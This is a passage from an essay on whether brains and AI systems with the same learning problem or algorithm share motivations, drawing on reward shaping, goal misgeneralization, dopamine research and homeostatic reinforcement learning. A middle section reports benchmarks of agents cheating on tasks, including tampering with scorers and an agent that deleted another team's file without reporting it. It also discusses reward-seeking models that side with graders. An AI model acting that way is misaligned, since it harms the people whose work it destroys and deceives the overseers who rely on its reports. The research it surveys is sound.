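| Lifetime reward | The brain learns to obtain food, warmth, company and much else | DQN learns to obtain a high game score |
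| Sensory prediction | The brain anticipates what the eyes and ears will report | Some networks learn to predict the next frame of a video |
| Text prediction | Readers anticipate words, as a small part of what they do | Most of a language model's training |
| Task reward | Pay, marks and praise for finished work | A later stage of most language models' training |

Reproductive fitness can be very different from the motivations that selection for it produces. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) treat selection as a learning process and show that, in the long run, it is an optimal method for the basic problem that evolving populations face. But the learner here is the population, and its members need not want descendants. Selection gave people a liking for sex and for small creatures with large eyes, likings that once led reliably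 to descendants. A couple who use contraception and dote on their dog are acting on these likings and are not confused about what they want.

Lifetime reward seems a closer match, since people and DQN both learn from it, but their rewards differ. DQN's reward is a game score, while a person's includes sugar, warmth and the company of friends. Someone who knew only that both systems maximize reward could not tell which of them would seek out company.

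The two prediction problems have a different weakness in that they don't rank outcomes. A toddler may predict that the bath will be hot, but she needs something more than that prediction to want to stay out of it. A language model could pick up preferences from the people whose writing it learns to predict, but those preferences would come from the text rather than from the prediction problem, which would be the same if everyone in the text preferred hot baths.

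Task reward is perhaps the best candidate for a problem that recent language models share with people. An apprentice and a model both get marks for finished work and can learn to produce whatever earns marks. But the apprentice also gets tired, wants lunch and hopes to impress her father. Her marks add to the rewards that evolution built in, while the model gets its marks after learning to predict text.

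We can always find a shared problem by describing things more coarsely. Hamrick and Mohamed discuss a hospital program meant to improve patients' outcomes by predicting which patients will deteriorate. Every nurse on the ward shares the problem of improving outcomes, but if we describe the problem as predicting deterioration, the program has more in common with a weather forecaster. They also point out that people disagree about what language is for. The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that it structures thought, and the psychologist Michael Tomasello that it serves communication.

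We can infer little about what any learner wants from such coarse descriptions, but adding details that make them more informative about people is liable to stop them fitting the network. For example, "learns from reward" fits both people and DQN. "Learns from reward in a body that needs food and sleep" supports many more conclusions, but it doesn't fit DQN.

### Many goals fit the same good behaviour

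Suppose that two systems did have exactly the same problem and both solved it perfectly. They could still have different goals. Part of the reason is a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Take any reward function $r$, and let $\Phi$ be a function that assigns a number to each situation. For a step from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, define a new reward:

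$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

As before, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The theorem is that a policy is best under $r$ if and only if it is best under $r'$. Engineers use this technique, called reward shaping, to give a learner extra rewards along the way without changing which policies are best.

The proof consists of adding up the extra terms along a path that starts in situation $s_0$:

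$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each step adds a term for the situation it reaches, and the next step subtracts that term. If $\Phi$ is zero wherever the path ends, or if the path continues forever and $\Phi$ stays bounded, only the term for the starting point remains. Every policy starts from the same place, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

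For example, suppose a small office robot starts in a hall. It can return straight to its charging dock, or it can collect the dirty cups from the kitchen and bring them to the dock. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let $\Phi$ be 4 in the hall, 20 in the kitchen and 0 at the dock.

| | Original reward $r$ | Shaped reward $r'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to dock | 5 | 5 + 0 − 4 = 1 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 0 + 18 − 4 = 14 |
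| Kitchen to dock | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Total, straight to the dock | 5 | 1 |
| Total, by way of the kitchen | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 14 + 0.9 × (−10) = 5 |

The kitchen route is better by 4 points under both reward functions. Under the original function, the robot earns nothing for reaching the kitchen and 10 points for bringing the cups back. Under the shaped one, it earns 14 points for reaching the kitchen and loses 10 for leaving. An office worker who watched a perfectly trained robot all week could not tell which reward function had been used to train it.

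The shaped and original reward functions differ, but a robot that perfectly maximized either one would make the same choices. The theorem holds for any layout of the office, so this would remain true even after someone moved the dock.

The difference between two goals matters only if they lead to different behaviour outside training, and a simpler argument shows that they can. Let $D$ be the set of all steps that any policy could take during training. Let $r_2$ equal $r$ on every step in $D$ and have any values elsewhere. Every policy then earns the same total in training under $r$ and $r_2$, so no training result can be evidence for one over the other. If the cups were in the kitchen every day of the robot's training, "go to the kitchen and come back" earned as much as "fetch the cups". The two goals lead to different behaviour once somebody leaves the cups in a meeting room.

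### When goals come apart

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues. They trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels of CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. They rewarded the agents only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right. Then they tested the agents on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still cleared the gaps and dodged the monsters, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

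When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. The rule for awarding points was the same in both versions of training. "Get the coin" correctly describes the problem in both, but a person who had only that description could not predict which agents would go for the coin and which for the far wall.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found a related effect in a language model. They trained a small, half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control without hints, each question came with a remark that another person had suggested one of the four answers. This hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The model earned reward only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. Each run used 1,600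 questions, with eight attempts at each. The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with hints that were always wrong. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong hints.

A random guess among four answers is right a quarter of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time doubles the reward. Training strengthened this copying even though doing the sum would have brought more reward, so predicting the model's behaviour from the best solution would have given the wrong answer. CoinRun was different because running to the end of a training level worked as well as looking for the coin.

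Soubki and colleagues explain the result with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

In a language model, $T$ is the average level of a trait, $s$ is how strongly a response shows it, and $\omega$ is the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The last term is zero for a trait like copying the hint, because a response that copies the hint does so at any stage of training. Only the covariance remains, which measures the extent to which the trait and the increase in probability go together. If half of the responses copy the hint, and a training step makes each of these 20% more likely and each of the others 20% less likely, copying rises from 50% to 60%.

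A trait can therefore spread because it correlates with success, even if it isn't part of the reward function. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, Soubki and colleagues kept the reward function fixed and varied how common a trait was at the start and how it correlated with response quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

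One equation covers both natural selection and the training of a network, but this supports the computational-level reply less than it may seem to. The equation follows from the definitions of its terms and holds for any process that makes some things more common and others less. We can't use it to work out which traits go together with success in a given population, so researchers have to find that out separately for people and for language models.

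What motivates a language model depends partly on what the model was like before training with rewards began. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how patterns that are already common at the start can become more common during training, so two models may learn the same rewarded behaviour for different reasons. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides evidence from real training. It found that what a model reads about AI in its first stage of training affects how well aligned it is, and that later training weakens this effect without removing it. Two models could therefore face the same final training problem and end up with different motivations because they had read different things.

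### Whether capable systems grow more alike

These results show that systems with the same problem can have different goals, but not that they usually do. Perhaps the differences shrink as systems become more capable. The best-known evidence for this is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who asked many language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a life. For each model, they gave every outcome a score, or utility, so that the model would usually prefer the outcome with the higher score. More capable models made choices that fitted such scores better and were less often circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Models that did better on a test of general knowledge also had more similar utilities.

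This is roughly what we would expect to see if a problem fixed a system's motivation more tightly the better the system solved it. But the models were also trained on much of the same internet text, and their developers had shaped them into the same kind of polite assistant. If the convergence comes from shared text, we can infer little from it about systems that learn in other ways. Because people wrote the text, it may also make models look more like people than the similarity of their problems would justify.

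Other researchers doubt that such questions measure preferences reliably. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that small changes in the presentation of the questions can considerably change a model's apparent preferences. A forced choice also produces an answer when there is no preference behind it. A man who has to say whether he would rather lose his left glove or his right will pick one, and may pick the same one tomorrow, even if he doesn't care which he loses. The models' answers probably do converge, but this is weaker evidence of convergence in what they would try to bring about.

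Studies of how AI agents behave at work show much less agreement. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, includes a benchmark of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that an agent should respect. In one case, an agent told to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

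The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and rates differ widely even among models from one company. Developers trained all of these models to predict text and then to complete tasks. Described this way, the models share a problem, but that doesn't determine whether they will cheat in one run out of a hundred or in most of them.

However, Gray Swan compared finished products and did not control for how companies trained them. The models differ in size, in training data and probably in how hard their developers worked to discourage cheating. Penalizing cheating changes the problem, so a defender of the computational-level reply can say that the models behave differently because their problems were different. This may well be true, but it makes the problem so specific that it includes one company's penalties in one year, and no human has ever faced that problem.

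A cheating rate also measures conduct, and it depends on what one counts as cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the models' actions may miss some cases. We also can't tell from a count of prohibited actions why a model took them. The agent that deleted the file may have given no weight to the other team's work, or it may not have realized that anyone needed the file.

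The evidence of convergence and divergence is compatible. Two accountants may agree on which charities deserve money even though only one of them pads her expenses. Similarly, a system's statements about distant outcomes and the methods it uses to finish a job before a deadline can depend on different parts of its training.

### What varied training selects for

In CoinRun, a few unusual levels were enough to make agents go for the coin more often, which suggests that sufficiently varied training might rule out most accidental goals. This would help the computational-level reply, because a richer problem would leave fewer possible goals open. But the remaining goal might still not be the one the developers intended.

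Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, working out what the grader rewards helps in every task that has a grader, while running to the right helps in one kind of game.

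A simplified calculation, which is not the framework's own, shows why variety in training environments could matter so much. Suppose training consists of 100 updates, each of which multiplies the weight of any strategy that succeeded by 1.1. In a single environment, a general strategy and a trick that works only there gain equally, so if the general strategy starts out a thousand times rarer, it stays a thousand times rarer. If the same 100 updates are divided evenly among ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick gains from only 10 updates, which multiply its weight by about 2.6, while the general strategy gains from all 100, which multiply its weight by nearly 13,800. Even if the general strategy starts out a thousand times rarer than each trick, it ends up about five times as common.

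*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a more careful toy model. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it takes over, and the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds the condition that what the model learns in one environment must carry over to the others. If nothing carried over in the arithmetic above, the general strategy would gain from only 10 updates in each environment and lose its advantage.

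People also grow up with varied tasks and varied judges. A girl who must satisfy her parents, several teachers and later an employer may learn to find out early what the person in charge wants. If varied training generally has this effect, it is an example of the kind of prediction the computational-level reply needs, one about motivation that requires no facts about neurons or chips. So far the evidence for this effect in language models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning made versions of OpenAI's o3 side more with their grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model.

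Even a general strategy leaves the model's aim uncertain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motivations that could do about equally well in the same training. One model might try to get a high reward for the whole episode, and another might try to get as much credit as possible for each action. Redwood Research sees no strong reason to expect the first kind in particular. Similarly, a pupil who works for marks and a pupil who works for the teacher's good opinion may hand in equally careful essays all year, and their work may differ only when the teacher announces that the last essay will not count.

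## Reward learning in brains and machines

Systems that solve the same problem can have many different aims, so defenders of the computational-level reply have good reason to look for a shared algorithm as well. Their best-documented example is temporal-difference learning, a method of improving predictions of future reward. Computer scientists developed it in the 1980s, and neuroscientists later found signs of it in the brains of monkeys, mice and people.

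In *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, Niv (2009) explains reward learning at all three of Marr's levels. The problem is to obtain as much reward as possible over time. The algorithm is temporal-difference learning, and part of the implementation is dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release into many other regions. Lecture slides from Princeton University (2022) define the problem more narrowly, as predicting future reward as well as possible. This is more accurate for the simplest form of the algorithm, which only learns what to expect. To obtain more reward, a learner must also use its expectations to choose actions.

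### How prediction errors drive learning

Suppose a learner moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ and receives a reward $r$ on the way. The reward prediction error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the future reward the learner expected before the step, and $r + \gamma V(s')$ is what it has now received plus what it now expects. The error is positive if things have turned out better than expected and negative if they have turned out worse. The learner then corrects its old estimate:

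$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error used to correct the prediction. The learner can make this correction before the final outcome. For example, a traveller can stop expecting a hot dinner at home as soon as she finds out at the station that her train is cancelled.

For example, suppose a light comes on and a monkey then receives juice worth 10 points. Let $\gamma$ be 1 and $\alpha$ be 0.5. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so we can treat the value of waiting for it as zero.

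| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 9.375 |
| After many trials | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Juice withheld | 10 | −10 | 5 |

On the first trial, the juice is completely unexpected. On the second, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 5, and this rise is a prediction error. Once the light fully predicts the juice, the whole error occurs at the light. If the juice then doesn't arrive, a negative error occurs when it was due.

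The algorithm also explains an odd feature of animal learning called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light before the food arrives, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

The match between animals and the algorithm is not fully independent evidence, because data on animal learning inspired the algorithm. One of its inventors, Richard Sutton, had studied psychology as an undergraduate. However, Niv notes that engineers working on control problems arrived at similar rules independently, and nobody designed the algorithm to fit recordings of dopamine neurons.

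### Recordings from dopamine neurons

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys that had to touch a lever after a small light appeared, in return for juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired a burst after the light instead. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate fell well below its usual level at the moment the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, and there was nothing for the monkey to see or hear at that moment.

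In the table, these three results correspond to the first trial, the trained trials and the withheld juice. The bursts returned when fully predicted juice came half a second early or late.

The neurons responded similarly to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. Their signal seems to convey how much better or worse things are than expected, but not which reward has arrived. Schultz and colleagues warned that a learner with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

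*A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) reviews experiments showing that animals learn from the dopamine signal, which recordings alone can't show. Mice repeatedly poke their noses into a hole if doing so triggers stimulation of their dopamine neurons, and monkeys prefer whichever option brings the same stimulation. Mice also avoid places where experimenters inhibit these neurons. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that dopamine helps to change the connections between the cortex and the striatum, a deeper region important for decisions. In the update rule, $\delta$ has roughly the same role.

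### Predicting a range of rewards

A more surprising match came from distributional reinforcement learning, a later version of the algorithm that improved programs that play Atari games. It learns how the possible rewards are spread out, whereas the ordinary algorithm learns only their average. One way is to use many predictors that differ in how quickly they learn from good and bad surprises.

Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A predictor with a learning rate of 0.3 for positive errors and 0.1 for negative ones settles where the two kinds of correction balance:

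$$0.3 \times (10 - V) = 0.1 \times V$$

This gives $V = 7.5$. Swapping the two rates gives 2.5, and equal rates give the average, 5. A reward of 6 would therefore produce a negative error in the predictor with a value of 7.5 and a positive error in the one with a value of 2.5. A set of such predictors keeps information about the range of rewards, which a single average would lose.

Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard looked for this pattern in mice in 2020. The mice received one of seven amounts of liquid, chosen at random, while experimenters recorded their dopamine neurons. Different neurons switched from a reduced response to an increased one at different amounts. If every neuron had compared the reward with the same average, they should all have switched at about the same amount. The neurons that switched at larger amounts also tended to respond more steeply to positive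 errors than to negative ones, as the theory predicts. Dabney and colleagues could reconstruct the approximate spread of rewards the mice had received from the neurons' responses.

This is better evidence of a shared algorithm than the original match, because the researchers took an idea that had proved useful in machines, worked out what it predicted about individual neurons, and found that pattern in recordings from animals.

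### Disputes about what dopamine encodes

Many neuroscientists still doubt that prediction errors fully explain what dopamine does. In *BI 194 Vijay Namboodiri & Ali Mohebi*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, the host read out ten theories of dopamine's function, compiled with ChatGPT's help, and wondered whether that was too many. Prediction error was first on the list, which also included motivation, attention, movement and social regulation.

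In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a rival account, in which animals learn largely by looking back from a reward to whatever tended to precede it, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. When they gave mice drops of sugar water at unpredictable times, the dopamine response to the drops grew with experience. The usual account doesn't predict this, because the drops never became more surprising. In 2025, Lechen Qian and colleagues replied with an experiment in which they gave mice extra rewards without any cue. They found that temporal-difference learning could explain the results if the model included a better description of the periods between trials, and that the rival account fitted less well.

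Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman argued in 2023 that dopamine sets how fast mice learn from their own actions, rather than supplying the error. In the notation above, dopamine would act more like $\alpha$ than $\delta$.

Representing time is another difficulty. In the 1997 model, a separate signal represented each moment after the light, though Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do this. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time* (2024) argues that the brain also has to learn its representation of time. The simple algorithm also implies that the error should move gradually back from the juice towards the light. If the example above had a halfway point between the two, an error of 5 would appear there on the second trial, while the error at the light was still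 zero. Schultz reports that small signals move backwards this way in some tasks.

Dopamine neurons also respond in more varied ways than the algorithm requires. Schultz accepts that they respond briefly to almost any noticeable stimulus, and that their activity changes more slowly with movement and arousal, but he argues that the prediction error is their fastest and strongest response to rewards and their predictors. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) describes the correspondence with temporal-difference learning as a partial bridge, and notes continuing debate about how far it extends. The evidence for some form of prediction error in the brain seems strong, but it is weaker for the full textbook algorithm.

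These disagreements affect what we can infer about machines from brains. In the table above, each trial closes half of the remaining gap, however long the monkey has waited since the last one. Dennis Burke and others in Namboodiri's laboratory found that mice whose rewards came ten times further apart needed only about a tenth as many trials to learn. A program with a fixed learning rate would not show this effect, so even findings about the pace of learning in brains may not apply to machines.

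### Two agents with the same algorithm

Even if a brain and a machine learned by exactly the same rule, would they want the same things?

A programmer builds two agents in a simulated house. Once a day, each agent visits the kitchen, where people are talking, and the study, where it is quiet. The first agent's reward function gives 8 points for the kitchen and 2 for the study, and the second agent's does the reverse. Both start with no expectations and have a learning rate of 0.5. Each visit ends the episode, so the error is the reward minus the old estimate.

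| | First agent: kitchen | First agent: study | Second agent: kitchen | Second agent: study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Day 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Day 3 | 7 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 7 |
| Eventually | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

If each agent now goes wherever it expects more reward, the first will seek company and the second will avoid it, even though they have the same algorithm, starting point and history of visits, and could run on the same chip.

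Someone who had studied only the first agent could predict much about how the second learns, but not which room it prefers. For both agents, each visit closes half the gap between expectation and reward, so three visits close seven-eighths of it. If the rewards changed, both would adjust at the same pace. If a bell always rang before visits to one room, the bell would come to predict that room's reward, and a second bell added later would gain almost no value.

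If a brain and a machine share a learning algorithm, we can therefore infer something about how the machine's preferences change, but not which preferences it ends up with. Niv points out that people learn to value money because it predicts food, shelter and other things they already want. A machine that learned in the same way would probably also come to value reliable signs of its reward, such as the sound of a coin dropping in a game, but we would need to know what its reward was to know which signs.

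The algorithm does not supply this information, because it takes $r$ as given. In animals, $r$ is not simply a physical quantity. Schultz describes monkeys that preferred the riskier of two gambles with the same average amount of juice. Their dopamine neurons also responded more strongly to signs of the riskier gamble. A more cautious monkey could have the same learning rule and the opposite preference.

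Language models are further from this case than the two agents are. Only part of their training uses rewards, and in that part developers often reinforce answers that score above the average of several attempts at the same question. This resembles learning from a prediction error, but the training program calculates the average, and the model need not contain any estimate of it.

### The lever that predicted salt

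In the examples so far, the reward for each outcome has stayed the same. In animals, it can change within hours. Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* that a learned preference can reverse without any new experience of the outcome.

Researchers trained twelve rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall, each with its own sound. One lever predicted a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Another predicted a squirt of sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The squirts came regardless of what the rats did. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

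After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the effects of a severe lack of sodium, a state none of the rats had ever been in. The next day, the salt lever appeared again, but without any salt afterwards. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change noticeably. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted such strong salt since the day they lacked sodium.

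Simple temporal-difference learning can't explain this. Suppose training gives the salt lever a value of −8. The algorithm changes a value only when a prediction error occurs, so the value is still −8 when the lever first reappears, and the rats should back away. If no salt follows, the error is $0 - (-8) = 8$, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the value rises to −4. Later trials would raise it to −2 and then −1, but never above zero. Even if the salt were now worth 8 points, the rats would have to taste it twice before the lever's value became positive.

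The algorithm still can't explain the rats' behavior if "lever while lacking sodium" counts as a new situation. The rats had no experience of that situation, so its value would start at zero, or below zero if they generalized from earlier encounters. They might then have ignored or avoided the lever, but they would not have nibbled it.

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) analyse the experiment at Marr's levels. They distinguish model-free learning, which stores only a value for each cue, from model-based learning, which stores information about what the cue predicts. A rat with only the stored value could avoid the lever but could not tell whether salt, a shock or a foul smell had made it bad. The reversal could happen only if the rat had learned that the lever predicts saltiness in particular and its brain could value saltiness according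 to its current bodily state.

### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Homeostasis is the regulation of conditions inside the body, such as temperature and the level of sugar in the blood. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use it to explain where an animal's rewards come from. They represent the body's state as a list of quantities $H = (h_1, h_2, \dots)$, each with an ideal level or setpoint $h_i^*$. The animal's drive is its distance from those setpoints:

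$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

The parameters $m$ and $n$ determine how strongly the drive grows with each deviation. If an outcome changes the body's state by $K$, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

In the simplest case, sodium is the only quantity and $m = n = 1$. Suppose the setpoint is 100 and a squirt of salty water adds 8. A rat with a sodium level of 100 moves from a drive of 0 to a drive of 8, so its reward is −8. A rat with a level of 80 moves from a drive of 20 to a drive of 12, so its reward is +8. The same drink can therefore be a punishment or a reward, depending on the rat's sodium level.

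This definition of reward is not enough to explain the salt experiment. If the rat had stored only the rewards it had received in the past, the lever would still have a value of −8. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a model-based version, in which the animal learns to predict the outcome itself and then calculates how much that outcome would reduce its present drive. Applied to the salt lever, this version works as follows:

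1. During training, the rat learns that the lever predicts salt, which would add 8.
2. While the rat's sodium is at 100, that prediction gives the lever a value of −8, so the rat avoids it.
3. When its sodium falls to 80, the same prediction gives a value of +8, and the rat approaches without tasting anything.
4. Once its sodium returns to 100, the value goes back to −8.

The rat must estimate that salty water will supply sodium. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge the effects of food and drink from their taste and smell, using associations that come from experience or evolution. Since these rats had never needed salt before, evolution seems the more likely source. Such estimates can be wrong. In the theory, saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness leads the animal to overestimate how much it will satisfy a need.

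Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximizes these rewards keeps its body as close as possible to its setpoints, provided that it discounts the future. The proof is easiest to see in discrete steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})\big] = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D(H_t)$$

The animal can't change its starting point $H_0$, so it maximizes reward by minimizing the last sum, its discounted total of future deviations. If $\gamma$ were 1, only the first and last states would matter, and the animal would gain nothing by drinking today rather than next week. The sum looks much like the one for reward shaping, except that in reward shaping an extra $\gamma$ makes the terms cancel completely.

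Some results fit the theory poorly. Keramati and Gutkin choose $m$ and $n$ so that a strong need makes outcomes that serve other needs less rewarding. A lack of sodium should then have made the sugar lever less attractive. Robinson and Berridge found no clear drop, though twelve rats may be too few to reveal a small one. The role of dopamine is also unsettled. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that dopamine neurons respond differently to salt depending on an animal's sodium balance, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region these neurons supply, did not change salt appetite. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (2022) used a homeostatic model to reproduce both approach to salt and avoidance of it, but also cites work in which exciting dopamine neurons made sodium-deprived mice consume less salt.

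*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) proposes a rival explanation, in which the brain's current state adjusts a cue's learned value when the animal meets the cue. In the version that Robinson and Berridge apply to salt, the adjustment adds $\log \kappa$ to the learned value, where $\kappa$ is 1 in the training state and grows with salt appetite. A learned value of −8 becomes +8 if $\log \kappa$ reaches 16. The adjustment has to apply only to cues for salt, since the lever that predicted nothing did not become attractive. This explanation also requires the rat to know what the lever predicts.

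Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives the computational-level reply some support, because its equations do not require living cells. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses this kind of reward in an artificial agent. If an engineer gave a machine a sodium level, a setpoint and the model-based algorithm, we could reasonably expect its interest in salt to depend on its sodium level, as a rat's does. But current language models have no such needs, and learning from prediction errors would not give them any.

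The salt experiment also makes it harder to say what "the same algorithm" means in the strong version of the reply. Robinson and Berridge point out that in earlier studies, sodium-starved rats often didn't repeat an action that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt in their new state. Rats seem to rely on stored values for some choices and on predicted outcomes for others. A program that only stored values might resemble the rats that didn't repeat the action, but it would be a poor model of the rat nibbling the lever.

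## How to test whether two systems run the same algorithm

Matching outputs are weak evidence that a brain and a neural network run the same algorithm, because different algorithms can produce the same behavior. For example, a rat that has stored only a bad value for a salt lever and a rat that expects salt from the lever behave alike until they need sodium.

### Errors, timing and brain activity

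*The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (Love, 2015) gives an example from research on how people learn categories. A girl learning to recognize spaniels might remember particular spaniels and compare each new dog with them, or she might form an idea of an average spaniel and compare each new dog with that. Psychologists call these the exemplar and prototype models. They argued for decades about which one people use in a classic learning task, because both predict people's choices very well. In 2013, Love and two co-workers compared each model's internal states with recordings of brain activity during the task, and the exemplar model matched better.

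Love argues that the algorithmic level is the best place to connect the computational and implementational levels. Theories at the computational level have too few constraints, since a theorist who finds that people behave suboptimally can revise the assumed goal until their behaviour looks optimal. Brain data alone are not enough either, since even a recording of every neuron at every moment would not show a teacher how to present a lesson. An algorithmic model specifies representations and steps, so researchers can test it against people's choices, response times and brain activity. Testing against all three seems especially important for motivation, since so many goals fit the same behaviour.

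A system's errors can reveal something about its algorithm even when researchers can't inspect its internal workings. Ku and colleagues describe tests of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Like people, these models easily spot an object that differs from everything around it, but as the number of objects grows, they get worse at finding one defined by a combination of features, such as a red circle among red squares and blue circles. They also sometimes attach one object's colour to another's shape, as people do. Both patterns suggest that the system processes many objects at once and that the objects' shared features interfere with one another.

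Timing is useful for similar reasons. People are quicker to confirm that a canary can sing than that it can fly, perhaps because they have to get from "canary" to "bird" before they reach "fly". An ordinary language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, so its speed reveals less about its algorithm. A reasoning model can take more or fewer steps, so the extra time that o1 needed for improbable answers is evidence about its algorithm.

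Language models may show human-like patterns simply because they learned from human text. Both people and language models rate notes an octave apart as more alike than some notes that are closer in pitch, even though the language models were never trained on sound.

### Changing an internal state

Love's brain evidence is correlational, as is the often-cited evidence linking brain recordings to network activations. Correlations can show that a system contains a piece of information, but researchers have to change that information to find out whether the system uses it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues constructed a small network containing information that an observer could read off but that had no effect on the output. Neuroscientists can intervene in animals by switching selected neurons on or off with light, and AI researchers can overwrite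 a network's activity directly.

Geiger and colleagues turn this idea into a test of whether a network implements an algorithm. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network's internal state, and changing that part must change the output as the algorithm predicts. When this holds, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The usual way to check is an interchange intervention:

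1. Run the network on a source input and record its state at the location that supposedly holds the variable.
2. Run it on a different input, the base, but replace the state at that location with the recorded one.
3. Compare the output with what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

For an algorithm $A$ with a variable $v$, and a network $N$ with a location $L$, the requirement is

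$$A_{v \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$$

for every base $b$ and source $s$. The arrow means "takes the value it had when the input was $s$".

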